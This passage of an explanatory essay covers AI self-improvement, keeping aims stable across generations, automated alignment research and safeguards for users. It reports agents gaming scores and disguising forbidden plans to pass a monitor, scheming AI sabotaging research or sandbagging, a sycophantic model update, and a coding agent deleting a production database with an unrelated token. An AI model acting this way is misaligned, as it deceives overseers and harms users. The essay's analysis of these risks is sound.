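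They don't think the objection is decisive, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Researchers can also learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that research labour could largely replace computing power in their baseline model. But they concluded that computing power could remain a bottleneck if progress depends on the largest experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call those findings inconclusive.

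Training also takes time. At two months per training run, fifty generations would take more than eight years. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. With a 30-fold gain, they could cut a run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a stronger system. If each run were a tenth shorter than the last, fifty runs would take about twenty months.

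A real acceleration might also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, which would produce growth spurts. Suppose two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and improving that process further saves almost nothing until somebody improves the other.

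### Less time to correct errors

Suppose people need three months to notice an unintended aim, find its cause and repair it. If the first software doubling takes a month and *r* is 1.2, software gets about 11 times better in the first three months and about 55 times better in the next three, so people working at a constant speed would fall further behind with every repair. If *r* is 0.8, software gets about six times better in the first three months and less than four times better in the next three.

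The threshold at 1 determines how the process ends but matters much less at the beginning. A sixfold improvement during a single repair is already a lot when the system can do all of AI research and nobody has supervised one like it. Eth and Davidson make much the same point with an *r* of 0.7, at which software would still improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. The case for doing alignment research beforehand therefore requires only that the first few months go quickly, not that there be an explosion.

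Eth and Davidson want developers to put protections in place before AI takes over AI research. These include alignment and monitoring techniques to stop a misaligned system from "poisoning" the development of later systems and passing its aims on to them.

### Keeping the same aims for fifty generations

If each generation has a 99% chance of keeping its predecessor's aims, the chance that the aims survive fifty generations is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If a checker catches and repairs nine out of ten errors before each new system starts work, the chance of failure per generation falls to 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the aims survive all fifty rises to about 95%.

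Inheritance preserves bad aims as well as good ones. If the first system has the intended aims with a probability of 0.8, and aims have a 0.95 chance of surviving to the fiftieth system, the chance that the fiftieth inherits the intended aims is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. Most of the remaining risk comes from the first system. Better checking won't reduce that risk if the first system does the checking, because it will compare its successors with itself. A capable system with the wrong aims also has an instrumental reason to check carefully that its successors share them. When human developers choose the aims of every new model, they can drop an earlier mistake. Self-improvement makes the first aims matter more mainly because a system that is good at preserving its aims removes that opportunity.

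The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but checkers may share blind spots. If a second checker also caught nine errors in ten, independently of the first, the chance of surviving fifty generations would rise from 0.95 to 0.995. If both checkers were copies of the same model, the second might miss every error the first missed and add nothing.

Sometimes the assumption is too pessimistic. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the method for passing on aims always works, and a 20 percent chance that it fails in 5 percent of generations. The average failure rate is still 1 percent at the start, but the aims have an 82 percent chance of surviving fifty generations, compared with 61 percent if the failure rate stayed at 1 percent, because a method that always works adds no risk in later generations.

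Worse, the failure rate may rise as systems become harder to understand. If it starts at 0.1 percent and grows by a tenth with each generation, the probability that the first ten generations all succeed is 0.98, so a developer who had watched them would have almost no warning that the probability of all fifty succeeding is only 0.30.

Yudkowsky made this argument without numbers in the 2013 conversation about oracles. In MIRI's transcript, he said he would trust a thousand trials to predict the next draw from a barrel whose contents don't change. But he didn't think testing an AI in simulation and then using it in the world was like drawing twice from the same barrel. Superintelligence would also change conditions nobody had been able to vary before. He thought each self-modification could be a critical failure, because an error in the part of a system that controls its redesign could permanently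 change its purpose.

Steinhardt thought this made minds sound too fragile. If a brain loses a part, the rest keeps working, and no single source makes the brain's decisions. He didn't believe that a system could give good advice 10,000 times and then suddenly suggest something disastrous. This is a good point about accidental damage, but it is less reassuring about redesign, which can change every part of a system at once. Yudkowsky replied that humans can't edit their own code.

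They also disagreed about how much testing could establish. To keep the total risk over fifty generations below one in 1,000, each redesign must have less than about a one in 50,000 chance of failing. Nobody could redesign a leading AI 50,000 times to test that directly. Muehlhauser compared the problem to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add spare hardware. Part of MIRI's research was about what an AI could prove about its successor.

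### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

An agent that acts only after proving that an action is safe might want to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The original agent can't check the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will think of things it can't. It needs a general argument that the successor acts only on proofs of safety and that whatever the successor proves is true, so whatever the successor does will be safe.

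The middle step fails if the successor uses the same proof system as the agent, because the agent then has to prove that everything provable in its own system is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, prevents this for any formal system that includes basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a particular statement is true if provable, it can already prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones such as "releasing this virus is safe".

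A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, though. Suppose an agent starts with a system at level 50, which can prove that everything provable at level 49 is true. The agent can then approve a successor at level 49, which can approve one at level 48, and so on until the chain ends at level 0. This is a poor fit for self-improvement, because each generation could prove less than its parent.

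Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors of its own design indefinitely, much as identical tiles can cover a floor of any size. They found several technical ways to make this possible, all with drawbacks.

Another approach was to give up certainty. At the time of the 2013 conversation, the researcher Paul Christiano was working on a form of logic in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own beliefs and gets them very nearly right. *Logical Induction*, published in 2016 by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and comes to trust its own future judgements. This was real progress on beliefs, but the procedure is far too slow for practical use, and trusting a successor's beliefs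 doesn't establish that it has the right aims.

None of this has become a method for aligning present systems. Language models don't prove that their actions are safe, and their developers can't define "safe" precisely enough to prove anything about it. In 2013, Steinhardt told Yudkowsky that he disagreed that reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, was widely acknowledged to be an important problem in AI. So far, developers have built more capable models without solving it. But the theorem rules out the simplest guarantee, in which an AI proves once and for all that it can trust successors that reason as it does. Anyone who hands the design of new systems to an AI will have to rely on weaker evidence and keep collecting it.

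### Improvement without a self-improving agent

Drexler rejects the picture of self-improvement as an agent rewriting itself. He treats AI research as a collection of tasks, such as designing models, preparing data and running tests, and expects separate AI services to automate them. These services would help produce better ones, so improvement could still be recursive and very fast. He argues that the most direct path to an intelligence explosion doesn't need an AGI agent. He also expects other systems to offer superintelligent abilities before people can easily build strongly self-modifying agents, leaving little reason to want such agents.

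In this picture, the fifty-generation calculation mostly doesn't apply. A service that tests translation software has no lasting aim to pass on, and its replacement gets its task from the development process. People could set that process's goals and monitor its results without approving every step, and Drexler thinks this needn't slow basic research. He also suggests guiding the work with AI models of what people approve and disapprove of.

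Alignment research would still be relevant, but more of it would concern the process as a whole. If a service that prepares training data picked up a subtle bias, every system trained on that data could inherit it, even if none of them ever rewrote itself. Drexler accepts that his model brings plenty of risks. People could use the services to build dangerous agents, and he calls for more study of how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services. His safeguards depend partly on keeping superintelligent systems from colluding, because they use some services to check others. He is fairly confident that this can be done.

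Developers have automated many research tasks, as Drexler proposed, but they tend to use copies of the same general-purpose models, often running as agents, rather than his specialised services. Those copies are more likely to share blind spots, so the more optimistic figures for independent checkers don't apply to them.

### A gradual takeoff

Christiano accepts that AI will transform the world quickly, but expects the change to build up over years. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be fast, since doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year.

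Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. Before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, somebody will build a mediocre one, which will already have sped up research. One objection is that human brains are fairly similar to chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have built a technological civilisation, so a small step can matter enormously. He replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI developers aim for useful abilities at every step. That seems a good reason to expect few sudden jumps, and it fits the assumption that Shah and colleagues make in their safety plan.

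Smooth progress can still be too fast to supervise. The model with an *r* of 1.2 has no sudden jumps, and each doubling is only 11 percent shorter than the one before, but software still improves 55-fold in the second three months. The effects might not show up in the world economy in time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not much better at most other work. Christiano's test could then indicate a slow takeoff while a fast one was under way inside a laboratory.

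If the takeoff is gradual, alignment research stays relevant and probably becomes more useful. Researchers can study systems that resemble the next ones, see which methods fail, and repair mistakes while the systems are still weak enough to correct. If, in the earlier calculation, a rushed developer catches half of the errors in each generation and one with more time catches nine in ten, the chance that the AI's aims stay the same for fifty generations is 0.78 for the first developer and 0.95 for the second. It also becomes less important to have every method ready before the process starts, because some of the work can wait for better systems to test it on.

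## If AI can do the research, should alignment work wait?

If later AI systems are good at research, they may also be able to do alignment research, perhaps much better than people can now. In the 2013 conversation about oracles, Karnofsky suggested that it would be better to solve the hard problems later, with advanced tools. Yudkowsky answered that there might be no time left by then, and that the tools might not be safe.

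### The case for waiting

Simple arithmetic supports Karnofsky. If 100 people work on alignment for ten years, they do 1,000 person-years of work. If a laboratory could later run 10,000 AI researchers, each as good and as fast as one of those people, they would do the same amount of work in about five weeks. They would also know what kind of AI they had to align. MIRI's early research on what an AI could prove about its successors shows how much that knowledge matters, because developers have since built very capable models without using the research.

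Yudkowsky also wanted to start early because he thought an AGI project would have to consider safety from the beginning. In MIRI's transcript, he says he never had much hope in showing safety results to a project that was about to destroy the world. He was happy to put a well-understood component, such as a vision system, into a Friendly AI, but he didn't think anyone could fit a safe overall design onto a powerful system that already existed. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different architecture because they need guarantees about its behaviour.

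Steinhardt thought the timing was more of a sliding scale. The more safety research people have done, the later a project can add the results. A team that builds safety in from the start needs the least technical research, but somebody has to persuade it to do so. Present practice looks more like his view, since developers train a general model first and work on its behaviour afterwards. But his view doesn't support putting off the research, because a project that adds safety late needs more research to have been done already.

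### The first automated alignment researcher

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith analysed handing alignment research over to AI. His key milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the researcher Jan Leike. This is AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. It needn't be superintelligent, and people may still supervise it. A "hand-off", after which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research, would be a further step.

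Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking whether humans could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence by themselves. He now thinks this was the wrong question. An alignment MVP should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could build the superintelligence, they could build the MVP first and have it help with the rest. They might be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence on their own. People already expect AI to take over more and more of the research on AI capabilities too.

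This is a good argument for choosing a less ambitious target, but a poor one for waiting. People still have to make the first automated researcher safe without its help. If they leave that work to a later system too, there will never be a safe automated researcher to start the process.

An alignment MVP might also not be enough. Its developer could have too little time to use it, or give it too little computing power and too few staff. Carlsmith takes these practical failures very seriously and says he has no clever answer to them. Perhaps no amount of expert-level research would solve the problem. People would then have to refrain from building superintelligence, or try to get better human researchers, for example through brain emulation, which he worries would take too long.

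### When nobody can judge the results

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do expert alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to align more advanced systems for itself. He therefore worries more that people will fail to get the work out of AI safely than that AI will lack the ability to do it.

This could happen even if the AI has no hostile aims. To train an AI to do good research, or to find out which version does it better, people have to recognise good research. Suppose an AI writes a persuasive argument that a design can never deceive its users, but reviewers miss a flaw in it. If they reward the argument, they are training the AI to write persuasive arguments, whether or not those arguments are correct.

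Reviewers can judge the research itself or the process that produced it. They usually do both with a human colleague, since they have decent evidence that the colleague is trying to do good work. They have less such evidence about an AI, so they need to check its results more strictly. That is difficult in alignment, where experts disagree about which existing human work is any good.

How hard it is to judge research depends on the kind of work. If success is a number on a test, almost anyone can see whether it went up. Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research is like ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. Conceptual research is harder to judge, because often people can only think about it. For example, it is hard to test on today's systems whether a method will still work on far more capable ones. Carlsmith would automate experimental work first and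 use it to develop better ways of checking everything else, including ways to detect a dishonest researcher.

He is somewhat reassured that the same problem slows down the automation of capabilities research and other sciences, so plenty of people have a reason to solve it. But he accepts that mistakes in those fields may do less harm, and that the solution could come too late in an intelligence explosion. Another problem is that a lot of capabilities research consists of making a score go up, so developers will probably automate it before they can automate the parts of alignment research that nobody knows how to score.

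### When the AI doesn't want the research to succeed

A scheming AI works against its developers to gain power. Carlsmith points out that such an AI could sabotage the research it does, or deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call "sandbagging".

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents might sabotage the research. They could falsify the results of an important safety experiment, slip bugs into the code, or hide dangerous goals in training data they generate for other models. If developers use them to judge another system's behaviour, they could fail to report what they see.

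Sabotage is harder to handle than honest error. Honest mistakes are scattered, so a reviewer who samples the work will find some of them and can estimate how many remain. An AI that sabotages its work can put errors where reviewers are least likely to look. People would therefore need either strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming or checks that work even if it is, and an AI that might be scheming is a poor choice to develop those checks. The problem is easier to manage if the first automated researchers are no better than top human experts, because people then have some chance of catching them.

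### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, meaning it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated from internal records, including Slack messages, that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and found no work at AL5. Because the index measures who does the work, it could rise a lot without research getting faster.

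OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. This claim is based on OpenAI's own measurement, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment.

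Neither claim gives the overall speed of progress. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with that model in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Anthropic was therefore still not claiming a sustained doubling.

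The best outside estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and takes no payment from their developers. METR published its findings in November, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks. The main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

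There are good reasons to be careful with this figure. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to messier ones. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

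Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model gave METR a much higher estimate, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such answers are weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much more productive AI makes them.

A large gain at one task can produce a much smaller gain in research as a whole. In a July note, METR (2026) considered researchers who spent half their time coding before AI and now produce eight times as much code. Under a standard economic model, their overall output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI mostly speeds up the less important code, the factor is between about 2.3 and 2.7. It is smaller still if the new code is just wordier than the old.

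These measurements give some support to both sides of the 2013 argument. The advanced tools Karnofsky described exist and already help with research. But at 1.9 times the old pace, two years of progress takes less than 13 months, and alignment researchers whose own work hadn't sped up would get little more than half as much done for each step in capability. The pace may rise further. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that AI was still adding too little to research productivity for the acceleration to sustain itself, but METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

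Companies decide how much of the new research effort goes into safety. According to Mint, in one sample week in July, Anthropic gave safety work about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of what it used for research that AI carried out. Automated alignment research can't keep up with automated capabilities research without enough computing power.

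### An experiment on ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI could do one part of alignment research. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, one kind at a time.

| Failure | What the model does |
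|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
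| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of success instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Some of these, such as hallucination, are mainly about reliability. Deception, power seeking and reward hacking have more to do with what a system aims at.

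For each failure, a group of agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor rejected any method that copied the behaviour of a stronger model or used the test data. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code before trying again.

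The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test had closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

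The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. In every case, the top method also helped on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers picked for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always improved behaviour in longer conversations simulated by an auditing tool called Petri. These results make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to pass particular tests.

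Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop a method. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on each. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pull ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks for damage to the model's abilities.

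Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct contest between the agents and the humans. The humans submitted an idea and never saw how it did, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and learned from the results. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the winning score. If all the methods were equally good and the scores had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Anthropic's summary also makes the agents' lead look larger. It shows the agents closing 85 percent of the gap on deception and humans closing 20 percent, but the human figure is an average across six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one.

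The experiment is better evidence about cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, against $150 an hour for a human researcher, so a laboratory can afford to have agents try far more methods. The agents also did no better in 30 runs that started from a human's idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. But the agents in both sets of runs had read the same human research and relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used a single published technique. In one run without the survey of earlier work, they closed 20.7 percent of the gap instead of 29.4 percent. Karnofsky's later tools are cheap and quick partly because people did research earlier instead of waiting for them.

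### Aligning a stronger model, and cheating

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to recursive self-improvement. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap with only about 2,400 examples. The version that Anthropic released closed 72 percent.

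That is an impressive result, but the two models were close in ability. The score also came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, and nobody tested whether the better behaviour would last through further training on other tasks.

A later check of the records found that agents in the main experiment tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent re-ran the same method hoping for a luckier score. Others copied the format of the tests into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported.

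This low rate wouldn't be reassuring at a larger scale. With a hundred times as many attempts, agents would cheat about 3,900 times, and a monitor that caught 99 percent of the cases would miss 39. The monitor in this experiment was the same model as the agents it checked, so it may have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The agents often wrote down what they were doing in their reasoning, which a scheming agent might not do.

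### What has to come first

The experiment depended on tests that people had already built. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it. Such failures can be serious. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release hadn't revealed misalignment as severe as it later found. An automated researcher that optimised against those audits could have reported excellent results without fixing the problem.

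Methods for checking AI-made research therefore have to be developed early, and there are already too few people to do the checking. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, which puts pressure on a company to require less human input. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of the most urgent. AI already does most of the checking, so people can rely on the results only as far as they have good reason to trust the AI.

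Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand for themselves how they train and test their systems, even when AI does the work. They would let AI judge the safety evidence only if there is a compelling case for trusting it. Their deadline for this is the point when a laboratory would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its researchers and engineers. If AI caused most of a near doubling in pace, Anthropic may not be far from that point. Clymer and colleagues also estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, and extra AI researchers can't easily speed up some of that work, such as changing how a company operates.

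Work on the aims of the first automated researchers can't wait either, because these systems will help write the training data and run the tests for their successors. Those aims can be fairly narrow, though. A system that does honest research, reports its own errors and doesn't try to influence the next model beyond its instructions would be useful even if nobody had worked out how to give it good values in general. AI can help develop the methods for this. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using Claude to look for better ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. But people have to be able to judge the methods it proposes without relying on the system they are checking.

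A good deal of other work can wait. AI is already a cheap way to search for training methods that correct measurable failures. It is also good at repeating published experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models reproduced about 20 percent of the results in one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. Much of the theory about far more advanced systems could wait too, as long as someone has found a way to tell whether an AI's theories are good.

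## What safeguards do well-intentioned users need on each path?

The grower who poisoned the river asked an incomplete question and sprayed before anyone checked the plan. People who mean well can go wrong with a capable AI in at least four ways.

Well-intentioned users can ask for the wrong thing. A hospital manager who wants patients seen sooner might ask for the schedule with the shortest average wait, and get one that treats the quickest cases first and the people who need the longest treatment last. Users can leave out a condition, as the grower did with the river. They can act on advice they can't check. They can also come to depend on the AI and stop checking even the answers they could check, because somebody who has found 99 answers correct probably won't check the hundredth.

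### An oracle leaves the burden with its reader

An oracle can't act on its own answers, so preventing harm is mostly up to whoever reads them. The reader has to notice anything the question left out, judge whether the answer is right and predict what will happen if they follow it. This is hard for people who consulted the oracle because it knew more than they did.

Doctors are better prepared for this than most readers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three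 of the six cases.

Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in gave the first group an average score of 84.9 percent and the second 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors didn't affect scores in the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points. This is good evidence that a course on AI and the freedom to ignore its advice don't fully protect people when that advice is wrong. But every physician had access to AI, so the trial doesn't show whether bad advice left them worse off than no advice would have.

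Experiments by Shaw and Gideon Nave did include people working unaided. Participants answered reasoning questions with ChatGPT available but optional. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people answered about 46 percent of questions correctly without help, 71 percent when the chatbot was right and 31 percent when it was wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes one experiment with 359 people, in which those who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7 percent of its correct advice and still followed 79.8 percent of its wrong advice.

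Given those accuracy figures, access to the chatbot helps overall as long as it is right more than 37.5 percent of the time. Relying on a good oracle therefore makes sense on average, and telling people not to trust it would usually make their answers worse. Safeguards matter most for the few decisions where a wrong answer would do serious damage.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some evidence against wholesale copying. In its trial in real clinics, a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. But this comparison doesn't test how physicians respond to a wrong recommendation. Bad advice has also done damage outside experiments. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* describes a breach at Meta, reported in March 2026, that happened after a software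 engineer blindly followed an AI agent's advice.

### Flattery

Readers have an even harder job if the AI tells them what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that made the model clearly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

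The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was a small alignment failure, because the model had an aim that its designers didn't intend and that their own specification discouraged. It is weaker evidence about harm, because OpenAI gives no figure for how many people acted on the model's advice. OpenAI could restore the old model within days, but it couldn't undo anything users had done in the meantime.

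*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on users' judgement. Two of its three experiments had appeared in a preprint in October 2025. Across 11 models, AI endorsed people's actions 49 percent more often than humans did. On 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

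In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model, over eight turns. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference, so labelling replies as AI-generated is unlikely to be much of a safeguard.

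These results cover advice and intentions, and nobody checked whether the participants later apologised. The comparison is also between two AIs, so part of the gap may come from the non-flattering model persuading people that they were wrong. Wanting to return to a chatbot after one conversation is only weak evidence of lasting dependence.

Users' preference for flattery still complicates alignment, because an AI that aims at its user's approval will learn to flatter. Better alignment could remove most of this problem, but only if designers aim at what users would want on reflection and can measure that by some means other than asking users whether they liked the answer.

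### From the question to the river

Suppose the grower asks again for the cheapest mixture that will kill the pest. The oracle's first chance to prevent the harm is to ask, before it answers, whether there is water near the field. Asking takes the user's time, and the benefit depends on whether they could correct a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that weighs the two. For example, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that it has misunderstood, and a question takes a minute to answer. If the user could correct a mistake in ten minutes, guessing wastes half a minute on average, so the assistant should go ahead. If a mistake would permanently destroy 40 hours of work, guessing wastes two hours on average, so it should ask. The grower's oracle should ask too, because nobody can bring back the fish.

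Present systems rarely ask about requirements that users leave out. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents working for simulated users, people left out requirements most often on tasks where they wanted information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8 percent of the time, and no other model did so more than 5 percent of the time. Only 24 percent of all the questions were about something the user had left out, while 53 percent were about something the user had already stated. Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask relevant questions that users could answer, and the model matched GPT-5 on programming tasks with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Even a well-chosen question fails if the user doesn't know the answer, as when a grower doesn't know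 that the field drains into the river.

The oracle could also include side effects in its answer, such as the mixture killing fish. This helps people who didn't know what to ask. But almost any action has hundreds of side effects, and few people would read a list of them all. So the oracle has to pick out the ones this grower would care about, which is an intent alignment problem.

It could also say how sure it is. Human experts hedge and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts people to question their advice, as Wharton Executive Education (2026) points out. Explanations are a poor substitute for stated doubt because, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they don't consistently stop people from accepting wrong recommendations and can occasionally make people trust those recommendations more.

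*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more encouraging trial. 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light both signals uncertainty and gives a second opinion, and the trial can't separate their effects.

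Before spraying, the grower could have someone else review the plan, but the reviewer needs to be independent of both the grower and the oracle's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but 45.5 percent of the time when it was wrong. An agronomist reviewing the plan should therefore probably inspect the field before reading the oracle's recommendation.

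Finally, the grower could make the action as reversible as possible. Nobody can remove the mixture once it is in the river, so the grower could first spray one corner of the field far from the water and wait a week. Only this safeguard can still work when the grower, the oracle and the reviewer have all missed the danger.

A well-aligned oracle would ask about the water, mention the fish and admit its doubts without being told to, so better alignment removes much of the need for safeguards on this path. The grower still needs the agronomist and the small trial, because even an aligned oracle may not know that the mixture kills fish. The grower can also ignore the warning.

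### When no one reads the answer first

If somebody connects the oracle to tools, as developers now routinely do with language models, its answers may lead to actions without anyone reading them first. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a mismatched credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything.

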